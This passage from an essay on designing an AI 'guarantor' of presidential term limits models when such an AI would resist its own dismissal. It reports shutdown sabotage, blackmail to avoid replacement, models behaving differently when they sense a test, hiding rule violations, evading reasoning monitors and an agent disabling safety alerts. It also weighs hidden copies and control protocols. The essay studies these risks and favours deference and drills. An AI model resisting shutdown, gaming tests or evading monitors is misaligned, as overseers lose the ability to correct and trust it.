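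If the guarantor is 70 per cent sure it is right, acting without permission is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring is worth 7 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the probability that the remover has been captured, because a sound remover allows only the right interventions and a captured one allows none. Deferring is therefore better unless *c* is above about 86 per cent.

If the guarantor is 95 per cent sure it is right, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the probability of capture. It now resists once *c* exceeds about 11 per cent. In general, a guarantor that is right with probability *p* resists once *c* exceeds 2(1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is below two-thirds, acting alone is worse than doing nothing, so it always defers.

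| How sure the guarantor is | Value of acting alone | It resists if the probability of capture is above |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 86% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 22% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 11% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |

If the guarantor relies on its own estimate to decide whether to defer, it is least likely to defer when it is most confident, and it may be confident and wrong. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure in cases where it is right only 70 per cent of the time, and the probability of capture is 20 per cent. It resists, which is worth 1 on average, when deferring would have been worth 5.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI overconfident in its evaluations will be difficult to correct.

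The relevant probability of capture is also higher than it may seem. A captured remover does harm only when it stops a correct intervention, so the relevant probability is that of capture when the president has in fact lost. A president who has lost and intends to stay has more reason than most to capture the remover. Even if only one president in fifty ever captured it, a guarantor facing such a president could reasonably assume a much higher probability.

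A larger penalty for mistakes would help, but only up to a point. If a wrong intervention counted as −200, a guarantor that was 95 per cent sure would never act alone, but one that was 99 per cent sure would still resist if it put the probability of capture above about 20 per cent. Anyone who wanted it to defy a lawful dismissal could try to raise that estimate, for instance by forging records of bribes to council members.

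Designers could instead require the guarantor to accept any dismissal that follows the prescribed procedure, whatever it believes about the people who gave the order. At 95 per cent confidence, this rule does no worse than acting alone if the probability of capture is 5 per cent. It does 0.9 points worse if that probability is 20 per cent, and 3.75 points worse if it is 50 per cent. The rule is therefore good if the country can keep capture rare, which depends on how it chooses and protects its removers.

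### Taking orders from a whole society

Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things, though he says in a footnote that this is false and raises difficult questions, which he leaves aside. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses AI agents that serve a developer, an operator and a user at once, observes that deciding whose interests come first is a governance choice, not just a technical one. Whoever writes a guarantor's mandate would have to make that choice in advance.

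Making the AI accept its own dismissal would first require settling who speaks for society. Dismissal needs a set procedure for the same reason abolition does. The mandate should therefore define a valid order by its form, such as signatures from five of the eight council members and a court's confirmation that they followed the rules.

Different bodies may still give conflicting orders. For example, the council might dismiss the guarantor on Monday, a court might suspend the dismissal on Tuesday because one council member's term had ended, and parliament might declare on Wednesday that the court had no authority to intervene. An order to stop should take effect until the dispute is over, with the caretaker filling in, and the mandate should name one court to settle the dispute by a fixed date. This limits the harm from a mistaken stop, and it works better than following the latest order,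 which would lead every body to try to issue the last one. An order to resume work should need the agreement of both the council and the court, because a mistaken restart could put a dangerous system back in charge of the army's machines.

The guarantor also has to treat an order to stop differently from an order to do something. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. A guarantor should let the council dismiss it but refuse the council's order to arrest the president's challenger. A president who captured the council could then shut the guarantor down but could not use it as a force against opponents.

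Retraining needs separate rules. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to build goals that accept updates, but warns that the same openness would let someone turn an AI from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves private interests. It therefore calls for care over who may make updates and through which channel. A country could forbid any alteration of a guarantor in office. An altered version would count as a new guarantor and have to pass the certifiers like any other candidate. This is stricter than Soares and his co-authors intended, since they wanted programmers to be able to alter the system as well as stop it.

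The hardest case is a dismissal order from a ruler who has captured the remover. Suppose the president's police are holding the families of five council members, and the guarantor receives an order with all five members' genuine signatures. If the guarantor may reject orders it believes were given under duress, its dismissal again depends on its own estimate. The mandate could give this decision to someone else. For example, each member could have a second signature that looks normal but alerts judges outside the president's reach, who could reinstate the guarantor within a week. But the president might capture the judges too. Any rule that lets the guarantor reject every order from a captured remover also gives it some way to reject an order from a sound one.

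### What AI developers ask of their models

AI developers face a smaller version of this problem, because they also have to specify whom their models should obey when authority is in dispute. Their published rules are written for assistants and software agents, but a guarantor built on today's models might inherit them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say on safety when those entitled to instruct Claude disagree. The reason it gives is that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for Claude, not that the company is especially wise. Claude may object to an instruction and decline to help, but Anthropic would regard Claude choosing another overseer for itself as a dangerous form of rogue behaviour.

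The constitution also covers overseers who have been compromised. Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, or that the company's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. The political economist writing for Free Systems objects that Anthropic could simply retrain Claude to believe that whatever the company does is ethical. Claude would then see no misconduct and would not become passive.

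In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of those values. A guarantor built on this principle would have some discretion when an instruction seemed not to reflect what people wanted, as with five signatures given under threat. It could also misuse that discretion when it was confident but wrong.

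Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 leaves less to judgement. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

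### Whether to accept a guarantor that goes passive

In a hypothetical case, a guarantor follows Anthropic's rule for compromised overseers. A president loses the election in November, and in early January her police seize the council's offices and signing keys. The guarantor concludes that its overseers are compromised, so it refuses to help the president but also stops acting. When her term ends on 20 January, she stays in the palace. The caretaker has the same evidence and follows the same rule, so it does nothing either. The guarantee has lapsed even though both systems did what their designers asked. A guarantor under Microsoft's draft would also fail if the only way to remove her was to work around an order from the captured council.

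The president may not even need to capture anyone. If she could convince the guarantor that its overseers were compromised, perhaps with a staged raid and forged messages, it would switch itself off.

There is still a good case for accepting this drawback. An AI that is allowed to resist whenever it judges its overseers illegitimate is only as safe as its judgement, and an AI with faulty goals would often judge them illegitimate too. People could not easily tell a guarantor defending the constitution from one seizing power, since both would ignore orders and have an explanation for doing so. Anthropic gives similar reasons for its rule, saying it does not want Claude's opinion of its overseers to license dangerous behaviour or leave any doubt about whether such behaviour is acceptable. A passive guarantor also refuses to help the president, so she has to find other ways to hold on to power.

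The argument against this is that capture is a predictable threat to a guarantor. A president who means to stay in power has every reason to attempt it, especially if the safeguard stops working once she succeeds. People may also have relied on the guarantor for so long that they have let other safeguards decay. If the president has an obedient machine army, the people may have no second chance to remove her, whereas a company whose model became passive by mistake could restart it the next day.

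The harm from a lapse depends on what the other machines do when the guarantor stops. If the army's machines keep obeying the president by default, a passive guarantor lets her take control of the country. If they stop obeying her when her term ends, and stand idle until the guarantor or a court recognises her successor, she still depends on soldiers and officials. But the country would then be poorly defended during a disputed handover, and a foreign enemy might take advantage of it. With this default in place, passivity is the better choice, because people can still act after a mistaken lapse but may be unable to if the guarantor wrongly resists. Without it, the president could turn off the safeguard in the very situation it was built for.

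### Four routes to a superintelligence that accepts correction

Rost calls corrigibility both the most important requirement for a superintelligent authority and the most paradoxical, because the AI would have to accept constraints it could overcome. He describes four ways it might come to accept them.

The AI might sincerely value accepting constraints, but Rost objects that this restates the alignment problem without solving it. A guarantor might go decades without a real dismissal, so the difficulty of the problem depends partly on whether training carries over to new situations. Thorstad criticises a model by Krakovna and Kramar in which training gives no evidence of how an AI will behave in situations it has never met. He argues that today's systems learn general concepts, so a system that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. If he is right, a guarantor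 that had been through thousands of practice dismissals would probably accept a real one. It is less clear that practice would carry over to a dismissal that the guarantor had good reason to think corrupt.

Alternatively, the guarantor might be built so that it could not resist dismissal, however intelligent it was. Researchers are working on this, but Rost notes that nobody has demonstrated a solution for an AI that capable. Requiring watchers to keep approving the guarantor's machines would be a step in this direction, as long as the guarantor could not forge their approval or talk them into giving it.

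The AI might also be unable to resist. Rost says this contradicts his premise that the AI is more capable than any human institution. A country designing a guarantor does not have to adopt that premise. A guarantor that can only read tallies and publish results has few means of resisting, but it also cannot do much about a president with a machine army.

Finally, the AI might reason its way to corrigibility by concluding that it can govern effectively only if people trust it and regard its authority as legitimate. Rost leaves open whether this is really different from valuing constraints in the first place. A guarantor has a further reason to accept a valid dismissal, because refusing would make it the kind of ruler it exists to remove. But it could reason just as well that yielding to a captured council would betray the public's trust, so it would defer only as long as it found the argument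 for accepting dismissal more convincing.

Rost compares corrigibility with the restraint of Roman dictators, who could receive full powers from the Senate for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the arrangement's success to the dictators' circumstances as well as their virtue. A dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, his community expected him to step down, and he would have suffered politically if he had not. When such conditions weakened, emergency powers tended to expand and persist. A guarantor would not have a career or a family in Rome to lose, so its designers would have to replace those pressures with limits on what it can do and machines that stop unless other people approve.

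## Checking that removal would work in practice

Before a country relies on such limits, it has to test whether the AI refuses to serve a ruler who overstays their term, whether it accepts its own shutdown or replacement, and whether the public could manage without it. Even an AI that accepted dismissal would be hard to remove if the police and hospitals could not work without it.

### Refusing a ruler who stays in office

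A guarantor fails this check if it does anything that helps a defeated president stay in office, even if she doesn't say what the help is for. The closest published test is the Dictatorship Eval, which measures whether AI models resist requests that would give someone undue control over others. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes running it on five leading models in March 2026. He used 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as mass surveillance and disinformation, with prompts at six levels of difficulty. Other AI models graded the answers out of 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance. Human raters had not yet checked the grades.

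When requests were open about their purpose, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of the time. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, complied with half of the requests, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent. The models refused less often as the purpose became less visible, and at the hardest level all five complied with almost every request. On the eval's leaderboard in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a total resistance score of 53.4 per cent and the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro had 11.7 per cent, according to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*.

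A president who has lost would have no reason to announce her plans and might only ask the treasury's AI to pay the army as usual, so good results on requests that state their purpose openly are weak evidence about this case. Hall points out that the same request can be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, depending on context that the model cannot see. A guarantor has an easier task in one respect, because its mandate can tie authority to a date. Testers could send the government's systems two sets of routine orders for salaries, fuel and duty rosters, all dated the day after the term ends, with one set signed by the outgoing president and the other by her lawful successor. The systems would fail the test if they carried out any of the outgoing president's orders or blocked her successor's.

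Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy", which the company says was inspired by Hall's eval. It covers willingly helping with coups, election tampering, and politically motivated surveillance, censorship or intimidation. It also covers the *autogolpe*, a coup by someone already in power, which is close to what a president who overstays their term attempts. The measure is one of several dozen in an audit of about 2,600 sessions. Two other AI models each tested Opus 4.8 on about 1,300 scenarios.

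Hall reported in Free Systems that Opus 4.8 had improved on earlier models. He also wrote that Anthropic uses his eval both to train and to evaluate its models. Anthropic's own account is narrower. The company says that none of its evaluations share prompts or detailed scenario designs with its training. The difference matters because a model that has practised on the test questions can pass without learning to refuse in general. Hall wants new scenarios that developers cannot see in advance.

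An AI that passes a test may still fail in another country or after an update. Anthropic found that whether Opus 4.8 would help with some sensitive requests could depend on the country it inferred from the conversation, so a guarantor for Tuvalu would need tests set in Tuvalu. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Opus 5, did better on its audit than any model it had tested before, but that the next model, Mythos 5.1, did slightly worse overall. Mythos 5.1 also accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily, which matters because a president who overstayed their term would claim to be authorised.

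Whoever operates a model can also change its behaviour without retraining it, by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's request. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States. Under ordinary conditions, the models endorsed authoritarian views in roughly 1 to 8 per cent of realistic writing tasks. When given a simple system prompt to promote such views covertly, 15 of the 17 shifted towards them. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused outright, and YandexGPT 5 hardly changed.

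The study measured the views that models expressed, which is quite different from serving a ruler. But it suggests giving testers the same access to a guarantor's instructions that a president's staff might obtain. It also shows that an interview can establish little. Across models, multiple-choice answers about authoritarianism had almost no correlation (0.01) with behaviour in the realistic tasks, while free-form answers had a correlation of 0.65. Einwiller and his co-authors add that a company could supply a well-behaved model to suspected auditors and a different one to everyone else. The certifiers would therefore have to confirm that the guarantor's machines are running the weights they tested.

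### Accepting shutdown or replacement

A guarantor fails this check if it delays or obstructs a valid dismissal, or if any machine under its control keeps working for it afterwards. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research tried a small version of this check on existing models. It gave them simple maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Palisade instructed the models to allow the shutdown, but three OpenAI models interfered with it in 12, 7 and 1 of 100 runs. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied in every run with that instruction, but some interfered occasionally when the researchers left it out.

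In Palisade's later runs with newer models, the rate of shutdown sabotage reached 97 per cent in the worst case. It varied with how firmly the researchers worded the instruction and whether they told the model it would never run again. A dismissed guarantor would often never run again, so tests that promise a restart may be too easy to pass.

In a related simulation that Anthropic published in 2025, models working for a fictional company learned that the company planned to replace them, and many took harmful action to prevent this. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that it was in a test.

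OpenAI has since found a gap in the other direction. It compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results seemed to depend on what a model thought the test measured. Models that guessed correctly respected the warning in 61.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 22.8 per cent for those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions.

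A guarantor could misjudge the purpose of a test, since an order to stop might test whether it obeys or whether it can spot a forgery. It should obey genuine orders and refuse forged ones, so testers need to use both kinds and check that it tells them apart by the procedure in its mandate. A guess about the test could produce a high score as well as a low one.

Asking the guarantor whether it would comply is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked models whether they had broken the rules of a task. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models identified their own violations and called them wrong less than half the time.

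Overseers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but this is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the research also found that newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, can better control what they write when told to, and more often get past a monitor that sees only their actions.

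In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) expect models' written reasoning to become a poorer guide to their behaviour as they grow more capable. It still has some use, since Anthropic found that the reasoning of Opus 4.8 matched its later behaviour well, and the monitor in AISI's tests caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. But a guarantor's written reasoning would probably become less reliable for its watchers with each new version.

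More drills help only if the guarantor cannot always recognise them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a guarantor would resist a real dismissal. If it would recognise every drill, that chance is still 10 per cent after 300 successful drills. But suppose a guarantor that would resist mistakes one drill in a hundred for a real dismissal. It would then pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300), so a perfect record would lower the chance of resistance from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

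Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that continued real work on a real, isolated computer. This suggests that a drill that interrupts the guarantor's actual work should be harder to recognise than one set in an invented country, and therefore a better test.

Even very realistic tests on today's assistants leave out a guarantor's power to resist removal successfully. An assistant that accepts shutdown gives up little, because it could hardly hold out against the people who own its computers, while a guarantor that can defeat an army could succeed. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes a takeover as a situation in which even Donald Trump would be as ineffective at stopping AI systems as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Nobody can safely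 give a system that much power to see whether it steps down. A guarantor would also be trained differently from today's assistants, with the removal of rulers as its purpose.

Designers learn more from a failure on a small test than from a pass. If a model interferes with shutdown to finish some maths problems, its makers have no grounds to trust a similar model with an army. Training it until it passes could make matters worse. Christiano warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

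### Copies, keys and processors

Storing copies of the guarantor in many places, as in the AI-enforced constitution, keeps a president from ending the guarantee by seizing one data centre. Forethought notes that an institution could also spread out everything else it needs to recover. But then whoever is meant to remove the guarantor cannot do it by seizing one data centre either.

Suppose there are 20 copies of the AI. If the police have a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, independently, the chance that they find all 20 is about one in a million. Even with a 90 per cent chance of reaching each copy, a remover would delete all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. Copies in foreign countries are the safest from a president, but deleting them requires the cooperation of foreign governments.

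The remover can dismiss the guarantor without deleting every copy, as long as no copy can run or command anything. The designers could encrypt the stored copies and divide the key among nine people, so that any five can reconstruct it. To dismiss the guarantor, the remover would stop it and withhold the key. A president would need five pieces of the key to start a copy for herself, and would have to destroy five to prevent a lawful restart.

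Encryption protects only stored copies. A running guarantor has its weights in usable form, so it might make a copy that needs no key. That copy would still need processors, so the remover has to know where the country's processors are and what they are doing. If the guarantor needs 500 of them and the country has 100,000, an inspection that overlooks 1 per cent leaves room for two copies. The council could hire an outside team to run a harmless program on hidden processors and see whether the inspectors find it. The arrangement fails if the inspectors miss the program, or if the army's machines accept orders from a copy after the remover has withdrawn approval.

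The people who control the electricity, the buildings and the keys must be able to act without the guarantor's help. If it schedules the guards, runs the electronic locks or carries the remover's messages, the off switch depends on the system it is supposed to stop. OpenAI has described a milder case in its own work. A user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent took this to include safety notifications and disabled them. A guarantor could likewise cut off its overseers by mistake.

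### Managing without the guarantor

A remover can have the legal right, the keys and the switch, and still not dare to use them. If successive governments have let the guarantor route ambulances and settle pension claims, people could die or go hungry after a dismissal, so any council would hesitate even if the guarantor threatened no one.

Dependence on the guarantor for information is harder to see. If citizens learn who won an election only from the guarantor, they cannot independently judge a dismissal that it calls unlawful. They can learn the result without the AI if polling stations post their totals on the door and newspapers and parties add them up. If 20 million ballots were cast, a hand check of about 27,000 drawn at random would confirm a two-point win about 95 per cent of the time. If the race was actually tied, the check would wrongly confirm the reported winner only about 5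 per cent of the time. It would catch a false count, but not forged ballots.

Public order depends on habits as well as equipment. Police officers who have always taken dispatches from an AI may not know who takes charge when it stops. Soldiers and officials, whose refusals once restrained rulers, may have got used to the guarantor refusing on their behalf. They would need practice in recognising void orders and a way to learn that their colleagues had recognised them too.

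If a country trains 200 people to run an election without the guarantor, and a tenth of the group leaves each year without being replaced, about 130 will remain at the next election four years later and about 86 at the one after. Those who remain may never have done the work in a real election. Humans should therefore do all the work in some elections, starting with local ones, where mistakes do less harm.

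### A 30-day suspension around an election

Suppose a country votes on 8 November and the president's term ends on 20 January. As a drill, the council suspends the guarantor from 29 October to 27 November and keeps the caretaker switched off too, to find out whether people can manage alone. The guarantor or a successor is back more than seven weeks before the president has to leave. A single council member can pause the guarantor for only 14 days, so the drill would need five of the eight council votes. It would also need dates announced a year ahead and a restart that the president cannot postpone.

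1. **29 October.** The watchers withdraw their approval. Engineers record how long each machine takes to stop obeying the guarantor, and then send orders in its name to see whether anything responds.
2. **30 October to 7 November.** Human staff prepare the vote and dispatch the police. Organisers cut one ministry's network without warning and time how long the staff take to restore its work by other means.
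3. **8 November.** Citizens vote, and people count the ballots by hand. Parties and newspapers compile their own totals.
4. **9 to 27 November.** Courts hear any complaints. The guards and the treasury rehearse 20 January, including an order from someone playing a president whose term has ended.
5. **28 November.** A public draw decides whether the old guarantor returns or a certified successor takes its place.

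Using a random draw to decide whether a drill ends in permanent replacement makes the drill harder to distinguish from a dismissal. If one drill in three ends that way, a guarantor trying to stay in office cannot safely treat its suspension as only a test. The country will sometimes give up a guarantor that was working well, which is acceptable only if it has sound successors ready.

The organisers should fix what counts as failure before the drill begins, because afterwards everyone involved will have reasons to call it a success. They might use limits such as these:

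| Measure | Failure |
|---|---|
| Time until the last machine stops obeying the guarantor | More than one hour |
| Processors running programs that nobody approved | Enough to run one copy |
| The count | No result within seven days, or a recount that changes the winner |
| Citizens who can find the result without an AI | Fewer than 90 per cent in a survey |
| Response to emergency calls | More than 20 per cent slower than in the same month a year earlier |
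| Essential tasks that staff could not do alone | Any |
| Rehearsed orders from the former president | Any that officials carry out |

The drill leaves the country unprotected when a president is most tempted to cheat. She could use the 30 days to arrest her challenger or seize the ballots. A court should be able to start the caretaker at once if anyone uses force, and the country should first hold the drill at a local election, then at a national one with only the guarantor suspended. It could also skip a year in which the president has already threatened to stay in office, but if officials cancel the drill whenever politics is tense, they will learn only how the country manages in calm years.

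The drill also cannot show what a president would do if the guarantor were never coming back, because she knows that it or a successor will return before her term ends. It tests the machines, the staff and the public. The organisers learn most by comparing one drill with the next. If the hand count takes three days at one election, five at the next and nine at the one after, the country is losing the ability to do without its guarantor, even though the first two results are within the limit. The council should then give some of the guarantor's tasks back to people and repeat the drill before anyone actually needs to dismiss the guarantor.
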